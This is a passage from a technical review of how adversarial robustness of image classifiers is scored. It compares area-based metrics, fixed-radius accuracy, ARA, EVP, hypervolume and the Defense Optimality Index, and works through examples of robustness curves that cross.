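| Fused, digits | 0.296 | 0.150 |
| Fused, objects | 0.084 | 0.023 |

The third design, the small network LeNet, scored 0.521 on MNIST and 0.097 on CIFAR-10. Kunhardt and colleagues concluded that MNIST networks are inherently more robust than CIFAR-10 networks, and that both the images and the task affect robustness. With 20 networks per condition, chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the gap, but there are doubts about what the scores measure.

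FGSM can miss nearly all adversarial examples on MNIST. Bastani and colleagues tried it on 10,000 test pictures at 20/255 and found one adversarial example, while their own attack succeeded on 7.15% of the pictures. A comparison between data sets needs an attack that overestimates robustness by a similar amount on both, even when the networks are undefended. Kunhardt and colleagues compared data sets but argued that they did not need a stronger attack because they were not proposing a defence.

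Some of the CIFAR-10 accuracies also rose again at large radii. True robust accuracy cannot rise with radius, so FGSM must have missed adversarial examples at large radii that it had found at smaller ones. Kunhardt and colleagues attribute the rise to pixel values reaching their limits, which brings accuracy back towards the 10% expected from guessing. If accuracy starts at 80%, drops to 2% at a radius of 0.05 and then climbs steadily to 10% at 0.3, the climb adds about 0.04 to the normalised area, a large part of a score such as 0.139. Counting an image as misclassified at every larger radius once an attack on it succeeds would have prevented this rise.

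Other results suggest how large these errors are. Multiplying the ResNet50 score on CIFAR-10 by the cutoff gives an average distance of 10.6/255 for correctly classified pictures. In Bouniot and colleagues' tests, a CIFAR-10 network trained in the same ordinary way had an area of only about 1.4/255 under PGD, counting mistakes as zero. On MNIST, the ResNet50 score corresponds to 44/255, while stronger attacks on the ordinary MNIST network described earlier had a median distance of 0.08, or 20/255. These comparisons are rough because the networks differ, but FGSM seems to have overestimated distances more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. If so, the ranking of the two data sets is right, and the true ratio between them is larger than reported.

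The word "inherently" is harder to defend, because a radius of 0.3 is less than half the smallest distance between classes on MNIST but more than the full smallest distance on CIFAR-10. Part of the gap may reflect that MNIST classes are farther apart.

Lower contrast could similarly explain the lower digit scores on the fused pictures. Averaging a digit with another picture halves the difference between its dark and light pixels, so a change half as large can turn it into another digit. If a network classified the digit as before and was unaffected by the object, its margins would be about half as large. The digit scores fell by about half, from 0.572 to 0.296 and from 0.313 to 0.150. The experiment therefore does not show that the conflicting object itself made digit recognition less robust.

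The lowest scores mostly reflect the spacing of the radii. The smallest radius above zero is 0.0125, and a straight line from full accuracy at 0 to complete failure at 0.0125 contributes 0.021 to the normalised area, so no network could score lower, however fragile. The score of 0.023 for objects in fused pictures is just above this minimum.

### Accuracy above chance

The Accuracy-Robustness Area (ARA) subtracts the accuracy of a naive classifier, N, before integrating. Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, define it as the area between the two curves:

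ARA = ∫ max(R(ε) − N, 0) dε

On CIFAR-10, N is 10%. The score is meant to combine accuracy and robustness without an arbitrary cutoff, since the area ends where the classifier is no better than the naive one. A classifier that always gives the same label scores zero, which solves a problem with the areas under both M and R.

Woods and colleagues divide ℓ2 distances by the square root of the number of pixel values. A distance of 1 then always means a change from all black to all white, whatever the size of the picture. If the accuracy falls from A to N in a straight line and reaches N at a distance S, the area is a triangle, S(A − N)/2. They compare two CIFAR-10 networks:

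| Network | Clean accuracy | No better than chance from | Triangle | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 90.9% | 0.03 | 0.0121 | 0.0124 |
| Woods and colleagues' | 68.4% | 0.07 | 0.0204 | 0.0197 |

In ordinary ℓ2 units, the two areas are about 0.69 and 1.09. The network with the larger area is less accurate at every distance below about 0.72 (0.013 when normalised), including RobustBench's radius of 0.5. Its area is larger because it is more accurate at larger distances.

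Under the triangle formula, a classifier can make up for low accuracy by reaching chance at a larger distance. One that starts at 90% accuracy and reaches chance at 0.02 has the same ARA as one that starts at 30% and reaches chance at 0.08, although few people would find the second one useful. Woods and colleagues also report an ARA of 0.0053 on ImageNet, 2.4 times the 0.0022 they calculated from published results for randomized smoothing. If those results are certified accuracies, the ratio compares an upper bound from attacks with a lower bound from proofs, so it overstates the difference by an unknown amount.

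### Accuracy above a useful level

McCoppin and colleagues object that chance is too low a bar, because people stop using a classifier long before it is reduced to guessing. In their example, a system for sorting handwritten mail saves a business no labour once its error rate exceeds 5%. Expected viable performance (EVP) therefore counts accuracy only while it is at least τ:

EVP(τ) = ∫₀^D R(ε) dε, where D is the radius at which R first falls below τ

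The application should determine τ. As a default, McCoppin and colleagues suggest a level that depends on the number of classes K:

τ = 1/K + 0.5 · √((1/K)(1 − 1/K))

This gives 75% for two classes, 25% for ten and 1.7% for 1,000. An earlier testing tool, ROBY, reports the share of a fixed range of perturbations over which accuracy stays above a threshold. If the threshold is 70%, ROBY's score does not distinguish 71% accuracy from 95%, while EVP does.

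McCoppin and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with three adversarially trained ones in ℓ2. The ordinary network had the highest EVP when the threshold τ was above about 95%. The network trained at a radius of 0.25 had the highest EVP for thresholds between 85% and 95%, and networks trained at larger radii did better at lower thresholds. Because the ranking depends on τ, EVP is useful to someone who knows what accuracy an application needs, but it is little help in deciding which network is more robust in general.

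EVP's main weakness is its sharp threshold. If τ is 50%, a classifier whose accuracy stays at 50.1% over a long range of radii gets full credit for that range, while one that stays at 49.9% gets none. EVP also cannot be written as an average credit per input, because whether an input counts depends on how many others are still classified correctly at the same radius.

A third straight-line classifier, which starts at 50% and reaches zero at 0.6, shows the differences between these scores. The figures are based on ten equally common classes.

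| Score | From 90% to zero at 0.3 | From 60% to zero at 0.3 | From 50% to zero at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full area | 0.135 | 0.090 | 0.150 |
| AUAC up to 0.3 | 0.450 | 0.300 | 0.375 |
| Same, divided by clean accuracy | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| ARA | 0.107 | 0.063 | 0.096 |
| EVP, τ = 25% | 0.125 | 0.074 | 0.113 |
| EVP, τ = 50% | 0.093 | 0.028 | 0 |

The last classifier has the largest full and normalised areas. It ranks second on three other scores and gets zero when τ is 50%.

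### Counting confidence

The scores so far treat an input as either correct or incorrect at each radius. The adversarial hypervolume, introduced in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2024), also takes into account how confident the classifier is. The correct label's lead is its probability minus the highest probability of any other label, or 0 if another label has overtaken it. For one input, let F(ε) be the smallest lead that an attack of size ε can produce. The adversarial hypervolume is the area under F, averaged over the test inputs, with radii expressed as fractions of the cutoff.

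In an earlier version of their paper, Guo and colleagues show that replacing every positive value of F with 1 gives the plain area under the robust accuracy curve. Since a lead cannot exceed 1, the exact hypervolume is at most that area divided by the cutoff. They estimate the hypervolume with PGD-type attacks at ten radii, using the value at the right end of each interval, as in the right sum described earlier.

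The hypervolume is meant to separate models that have almost the same robust accuracy. Two ResNet-18 networks had robust accuracies of 76.28% and 76.34% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, but their hypervolumes were 0.725 and 0.589. Guo and colleagues trained the network with the larger hypervolume themselves.

Such a difference may not involve any margin, because confidence can change without moving a decision boundary. Suppose a network gives its two labels raw scores of 2 and 1. The usual conversion turns these into probabilities of 73% and 27%, a lead of 0.46. Doubling every raw score raises the lead to 0.76 but doesn't change the label the network gives any input. Scaling the scores can therefore raise a network's hypervolume without making it harder to attack.

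The problem also appeared in Guo and colleagues' own experiment. When they left synthetic images out of the training data, robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 54.70% to 40.84%, while the hypervolume rose from 0.462 to 0.563. They attribute the rise to overconfidence and recommend considering both measures.

They also present the hypervolume as a way to detect small gains from weak defences, such as compressing a picture before classifying it, but the published evidence for this is inconsistent. In the later version of the paper, JPEG compression raises robust accuracy in ℓ2 from 0.35% to 7.61%, yet the hypervolume is lower with compression (0.052) than without it (0.169). The earlier version lists the same value with compression but 0.0009 without it, so the later table may combine results from two set-ups.

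## Comparing classifiers whose curves cross

If one classifier's curve lies above another's at every radius, no choice of radius, cutoff or weights can reverse their order. The difference between two weighted scores is

∫ w(ε) (R_A(ε) − R_B(ε)) dε

and this cannot be negative if R_A is never below R_B. Economists call this relation first-order stochastic dominance. It compares distributions of margins, not individual inputs. Suppose classifier A has margins of 1 and 2 on two inputs, and classifier B has margins of 1.5 and 0.5 on the same inputs. A's curve is never below B's, although B has the larger margin on the first input.

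Scores that divide by a classifier's own clean accuracy can rank a classifier lower even when its curve is higher everywhere. For example, a classifier whose accuracy falls in a straight line from 90% to 45% at the cutoff is always more accurate than one that stays at 40%, but its normalised area is 0.75 and the other's is 1.

If the curves cross, the ranking depends on how the radii are weighted, since either classifier wins if all the weight is on a radius where it is ahead. Different weightings can still give the same ranking. Suppose each weighting gives a smaller radius at least as much weight as a larger one. Each is then a mixture of weightings that are uniform up to some cutoff and zero beyond it. A classifier with the larger area under its curve up to every cutoff therefore wins under all of them, even if its curve is lower at some radii.

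### Curves that swap order at chosen radii

Risse and colleagues proved that two curves can cross any number of times. For any two finite sets of radii with no radius in common, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every radius in the first set and the other at every radius in the second.

Their proof uses inputs on a line, and nine inputs are enough to show how it works. Classifier A has its boundary at −5 and classifier B at 5. Class 0 has one input at −5.5, two at −7.5 and two at −9.5. Class 1 has two inputs at 6.5 and two at 8.5. Both classifiers label all nine correctly.

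| Radius | Inputs that survive, A | Inputs that survive, B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | – |
| 1 | 8 | 9 | B |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | A |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | B |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | A |

Each input is close to only one of the two boundaries, so we can add a drop to either curve without affecting the other. With more inputs and a wider gap between the boundaries, we can make the curves cross at any finite list of radii.

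In their main text, Risse and colleagues state the result for any two disjoint sets, which is too broad. For example, one curve cannot be higher than another at every rational radius and lower at every irrational radius, because these curves never rise and are therefore continuous at almost every radius. The theorem also lets one choose the data along with the classifiers, so it does not show how often curves cross on a given data set.

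### Reversals between trained networks

In 2020, few researchers would have noticed if two classifiers' curves crossed. That year, Risse and colleagues counted 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three recent machine learning conferences. Twelve gave results for a single radius, five for a handful, and only five for a wide range. Three of those last five were about randomized smoothing, which produces a radius for each input anyway.

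Risse and colleagues then compared five small CIFAR-10 networks of the same design. "Robust loss" training minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, and the two margin penalties push decision boundaries away from the training images. These are the networks' robust accuracies under PGD, converted from the published errors.

| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
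| Adversarial | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Adversarial, with a margin penalty | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin penalty for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training has the highest robust accuracy of all five methods at 1/255 and the lowest of the four robust methods at 8/255. The one-point gap between 8% and 9% could be due to chance, but the 19-point gap to robust loss training is too large to be chance. Attack error may explain some of the larger gap, since Risse and colleagues used PGD with a software library's default settings.

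Robust loss training has the larger area under its curve. If straight lines join the published points, its curve crosses the one for adversarial training at about 2/255, and the area between 1/255 and 8/255 is 2.9/255 for robust loss training and 2.2/255 for adversarial training. Adversarial training cannot make up this difference of about 0.7/255 at radii below 1/255. The robust loss curve is at least 57% there, so adversarial training leads by at most 43 points, which amounts to an area of at most 0.43/255.

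In the same year, Dong and colleagues found reversals in a larger benchmark of 15 attacks and 16 models, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES was more accurate than an adversarially trained one at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05 (13/255), but less accurate at 0.15 (38/255). The larger radius exceeds 34/255, where the robustness requirements for the closest CIFAR-10 pictures of different classes start to conflict. If the curves cross only near that radius, the reversal has little practical importance.

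Their results for two other CIFAR-10 models, RSE and "Convex", under the BIM attack imply that the curves cross at a smaller radius. RSE adds random noise inside the network and averages several predictions, while "Convex" was trained with provable bounds.

| | RSE | Convex |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 86.1% | 66.3% |
| Median distance | 0.018 (4.6/255) | 0.016 (4.1/255) |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 23.5% | 34.3% |

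RSE is more accurate on unchanged pictures and has the larger median distance, but Convex's robust accuracy is almost 11 points higher at 8/255. Straight lines through these points cross at about 5/255. The area up to 8/255 is about 4.4/255 for RSE and 4.0/255 for Convex, so the area and the robust accuracy at 8/255 give opposite rankings.

Dong and colleagues also found that the order of two models could change with the number of attack steps. The choice of attack can change it too. RSE ranked fourth of the eight CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 under BIM. It ranked first under NES because its random noise disrupts the gradient estimates that NES makes from the model's output scores. NES must have missed many adversarial examples, so this reversal comes from attack error, whereas a crossing between two true curves would remain even if every attack were perfect.

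Dong and colleagues concluded that researchers should report robustness mainly with curves. Curves show where the ranking of classifiers reverses between radii, but a curve from one weak attack would still have overstated RSE's robustness.

### Training for one radius

A network's curve can bend near its training radius. Risse and colleagues saw this when they combined adversarial training with a margin penalty. The curves for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST both changed slope at about the training radius of 0.1 in ℓ∞. Those for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, with training radii of 2/255 and 4/255, showed no such clear change.

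Risse and colleagues suggest that the bend could be a sign of overfitting to the training radius. If training rewards a network only for withstanding changes up to 0.1, moving a boundary from 0.11 to 0.2 away from an input earns no further reward. The network may end up with many margins just beyond 0.1, so it does well in a test at 0.1 and much worse at 0.12. The data can also make margins cluster, as the nearly black-and-white pixels of MNIST do, so a bend does not prove overfitting. If attackers could not exceed 0.1, the bend would do no harm.

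In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring such drops with the stability constant, the largest change in accuracy per unit of attack strength between an attack used in training and another of nearly the same strength. The MNIST network with the long plateau, for example, loses an average of 9.5 points per 0.01 just beyond its training radius, compared with less than 0.4 before it.

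A network can do better at a given test radius if it is trained at a larger one. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) trained networks at a series of radii and tested each with 20-step PGD at several others. At all four test radii plotted, the network with the lowest error had a somewhat larger training radius. A comparison at 8/255 can therefore favour a method partly because its inventors trained at 10/255 rather than 8/255. Comparing whole curves makes such a choice easier to spot, since a network trained at a larger radius often has lower accuracy at small ones.

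### Crossings in another norm

Two curves may cross in one norm but not in another. This can happen even for linear classifiers. Changing the norm only stretches a linear classifier's curve, but the stretch factor depends on the classifier's weights, so one curve can stretch more than the other.

Suppose classifier A labels a point by the sign of x₁, and classifier B by the sign of x₁ + x₂. The test inputs are (1, 0.2), which is positive, and (−1, −0.8), which is negative. Both classifiers label both correctly. The margin formula for linear classifiers gives these results:

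| Norm | Margins, A | Margins, B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1, 1 | 0.6, 0.9 | A |
| ℓ2 | 1, 1 | 0.85, 1.27 | A at radii below 1, B above |
| ℓ1 | 1, 1 | 1.2, 1.8 | B |

A's curve is never below B's in ℓ∞, the curves cross in ℓ2, and B's curve is never below A's in ℓ1. A's weights are all on one coordinate, so the same perturbation is the smallest that changes its prediction in every norm. B uses both coordinates, which makes it more vulnerable to changes that spread over both.

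Risse and colleagues constructed a similar example and also found the effect in two networks trained on CIFAR-10. One was trained with a margin penalty and adversarial training for an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, and the other with the penalty for both ℓ1 and ℓ∞. The network trained for ℓ2 was more robust at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, while the other was more robust at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1. The plots for the two norms looked much alike, but the two networks' curves were so close that small differences in shape changed which network was more robust at the customary radii.

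### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues rank classifiers by area with their Defense Optimality Index (DOI). They start from a set of models and run their attack ensemble on the same inputs for each. For every input, they keep the largest distance that any model achieves:

d_def(x) = max over models f of d(x; f)

Here d(x; f) is the smallest distance the ensemble finds for model f, or zero if f mislabels x from the start. The curve of these largest distances is the defence frontier. The index for a model is

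DOI(f) = area under the curve of f / area under the defence frontier

Both areas extend to the radius where the frontier reaches zero. No model has a distance larger than this radius, so the upper area is the model's mean found distance.

Of the two classifiers from the section on cutoffs, one has margins of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, and the other has 0.3 on every input. Taking the larger of the two margins on each input gives 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.48. Dividing each classifier's mean margin by 0.48 gives an index of 0.40/0.48 = 83% for the first and 0.30/0.48 = 63% for the second.

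If we add a third classifier that has a margin of 0.9 on the first input and mislabels the rest, the mean of the largest margins rises to 0.60, even though the new classifier's curve is never above that of the uneven classifier. The indices of the other two classifiers fall to 67% and 50%. Scionis and colleagues describe the frontier as the maximum robustness at each radius, but their formula takes the maximum for each input. This can give a higher curve, so even a poor model can lower every other model's score.

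For a fixed set of inputs and found distances, ranking models by DOI gives the same order as ranking them by area, because all the models share one denominator. An earlier relative score, the competitiveness ratio of Dai and colleagues, lacks this property. It divides a model's accuracy under each attack by the best accuracy for that attack, then averages the ratios. Suppose model A has accuracies of 80% and 20% at two radii, and model B has 60% and 35%. If the best accuracies are 80% and 35%, A scores 79% and B scores 88%. If someone then finds a model with 70% accuracy at the larger radius, the scores become 64% and 63%, and A moves ahead of B although neither model has changed.

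Scionis and colleagues fix and publish their reference set of models so that scores stay comparable over time. A new classifier could then score above 100%, because the 100% limit applies only to models that helped define the frontier.

A stronger attack can also raise a model's index, even though it can only lower the model's area. Under the ℓ0 norm on CIFAR-10, one model's index rose from 60.8% to 64.6% when the attack budget grew from 4,000 to 12,000 queries, because the frontier fell faster than the model's own curve. The models' order also changed slightly, but in six of the eight combinations of norm and data set it was the same at every budget.

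### Radius and area rankings of 30 models

Scionis and colleagues calculated the index in four norms for the 30 models they had used to build and test their ensembles, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. They also ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten radii. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places in the ranking as the radius varied. In ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because several models with similar accuracies can be separated by only a few images.

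The table compares the CIFAR-10 rankings in ℓ2 at the usual radius of 0.5 with the rankings by DOI. Both sets come from the ensemble with 12,000 queries.

| Model | Norm used in training | Robust accuracy at 0.5 | Rank at 0.5 | DOI | Rank by DOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C11 | ℓ2 | 77.1% | 1 | 82.0% | 1 |
| C2 | ℓ2 | 73.4% | 2 | 70.4% | 4 |
| C13 | ℓ2 | 73.3% | 3 | 74.2% | 2 |
| C19 | ℓ∞ | 70.3% | 5 | 59.5% | 8 |
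| C8 | ℓ1 | 62.2% | 14 | 73.9% | 3 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 58.9% | 15 | 60.4% | 7 |

C8 is more than 11 points behind C2 at radius 0.5, but the area under its curve is larger. Its curve must therefore be well above C2's over some other range of radii. Whether C8 is the third most robust model or the fourteenth depends on how much that range matters.

The two rankings agree much more closely in ℓ∞, where no CIFAR-10 model with a robust accuracy above zero moves more than two places between 8/255 and the DOI. The order still changes at the top. C6 has a robust accuracy of 66.7% at 8/255, behind C4 (67.9%) and C19 (67.8%), but its DOI is 87.7%, compared with 83.8% for C4 and 83.7% for C19. C17 and C20 also swap places, as do C1 and C18. On ImageNet, I3 ranks first at 4/255 and fourth by DOI. Some of the gaps at the fixed radius could be due to chance. For example, C6 trails C4 by only 12 of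 1,000 pictures.

These results are hard to reconcile with a figure caption in the same paper, which lists I1 and I3 as the only ℓ∞ pair observed to reverse its order beyond the reference radius. C6 is behind C4 at 8/255 but has the larger area, so their measured curves must cross. The caption could be right if C6's whole advantage lies below 8/255. C6's area is at least 66.7% of 8/255, so its lead of 3.9 points in the DOI corresponds to an area difference of at least 0.24/255. C6 would therefore need an average lead of at least 3 points below 8/255, then fall behind by the time the radius reaches 8/255 and not regain the lead at any larger radius. A crossing beyond 8/255 seems more likely, in which case the caption omits at least one pair.

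Changing the norm affects the order more than replacing one radius with an area. These are the DOI ranks of six CIFAR-10 models.

| Model | Norm used in training | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| C10 | ℓ∞ | 19 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

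C10 and C11 share a network design and a research team, but C11 is ahead of C10 in every norm except ℓ∞. C9 was trained for several norms but is not strong in all of them. The ImageNet ranks agree better across norms, with I4, I9 and I10 in the top four in every norm. Comparing areas doesn't require choosing a radius, but it still requires choosing a norm.

### Rejecting a candidate early

Scionis and colleagues propose saving queries by testing for dominance. They reject a new classifier B if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below the curve of an established classifier A after 12,000. If the curves cross or nearly touch, they continue the same attack run on B with a larger budget.

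In the paper's example, C9 is rejected because its ℓ∞ curve lies entirely below that of C6. The same rule works for areas if the only question is which classifier has the larger average margin.

The rule relies on this chain at every radius:

true curve of B ≤ B after 12,000 queries ≤ B after 4,000 queries < A after 12,000 queries

The chain does not limit how far A's true curve may be below its measured one, so the rule does not show that A is more robust. Showing that would require a certified curve for A that is above B's measured curve, but certified curves are rarely available or tight for large networks.

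The conclusion about C6 and C9 is probably right, because the gap is about 31 points at 8/255 and AutoAttack and the ensemble agree on C6's robust accuracy to within 0.2 points. Comparisons with smaller gaps are riskier. For example, RobustBench lists the CIFAR-100 model MeanSparse at 44.78% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, ahead of the model it is based on, at 42.67%. An attack that replaced MeanSparse's unhelpful gradients with approximate ones lowered its accuracy to 42.25%, while the best attack on the original model lowered that model's accuracy only to 42.66%. A comparison based on the AutoAttack results at this radius would have made MeanSparse the established leader and the original model the rejected candidate.

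Much larger falls are possible when the first attack is weak. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 42 pretrained image networks, each with a newly trained final layer, at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*. They measured the share of correctly labelled images that survived PGD with 10 steps and with 200. The share fell from 60.1% to 8.4% for ViT-B/16, but by only 2.0 points for DINO ViT-S/16. Seventeen of the 42 networks lost at least 20 points.

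The result of the 10-step attack did not predict the later fall, with which it had a rank correlation of −0.006. Huang and colleagues found a better predictor, which they call drift, that can be computed from the same attack. Suppose the gradient predicts that an attack can reduce the correct label's lead in score over the runner-up by at most 1.0. One step reduces the lead by 0.8, and ten steps reduce it by 1.7. The drift is the extra reduction after the first step divided by the predicted maximum, (1.7 − 0.8)/1.0 = 0.9. A large drift means that ten steps reduced the lead much more than one step did, so further steps may reduce it more. A network's median drift had a rank correlation of 0.811 with its later fall.

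This could help someone decide which established classifiers to test with another attack before using them as a standard. If there were enough computing time to retest 11 of the 42 networks, choosing those with the largest drift would find 11 of the 17 fragile ones. Choosing those with the highest share of surviving pictures would find five, about as many as choosing at random.

The test is harsher than the situation for which Scionis and colleagues designed their rule. Huang and colleagues used networks without adversarial training, and their short attack needs about 200 queries per picture and their long one about 4,000, counted as in AttackBench. The measured robustness of an established classifier that has already faced 12,000 queries should therefore fall less under further attack. But drift compares attacks that use the same gradients, so it may not reveal a defence that misleads all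 of them.

### One area or a fixed radius

The case for a fixed radius is that a threat model should specify which changes count. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) takes its radii from the literature and states that changes within them should not alter the correct label. It also lists excessively large perturbations among the flaws of an earlier benchmark. With a common radius, everyone can direct their strongest attacks at the same target, which is how the error in the MeanSparse result came to light.

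The DOI avoids choosing a single radius by weighting every radius equally, out to the largest distance that any model in the set achieves on any picture. Equal weighting is still a choice, and it ranks C8 ahead of C2 in ℓ2 partly because of radii that a particular attacker might never use. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends extending curves until accuracy reaches zero, but mainly as a diagnostic. A curve that never reaches zero can reveal a broken attack, which is a good reason to plot large radii but not to include them in the score.

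Some evidence supports giving small radii more weight. In human trials reported in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people often noticed changes of 8/255 but did poorly at detecting small ones. The researchers conclude that small perturbations are the greater risk when a human operator could spot an altered image. The argument does not apply to a system that nobody watches, because an attacker can then use the largest change that works.

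The ranking of RSE and Convex depends on how the radii are weighted. If straight lines join the published points, RSE has the larger area at every cutoff up to 8/255, so it ranks first under any weighting that stops there and never gives a larger radius more weight than a smaller one. But Convex is the better choice for an operator who expects every attacker to use the full 8/255. For such a pair, the radius where the curves cross, about 5/255, is more useful than either ranking, because readers can compare it with the attacks they expect.
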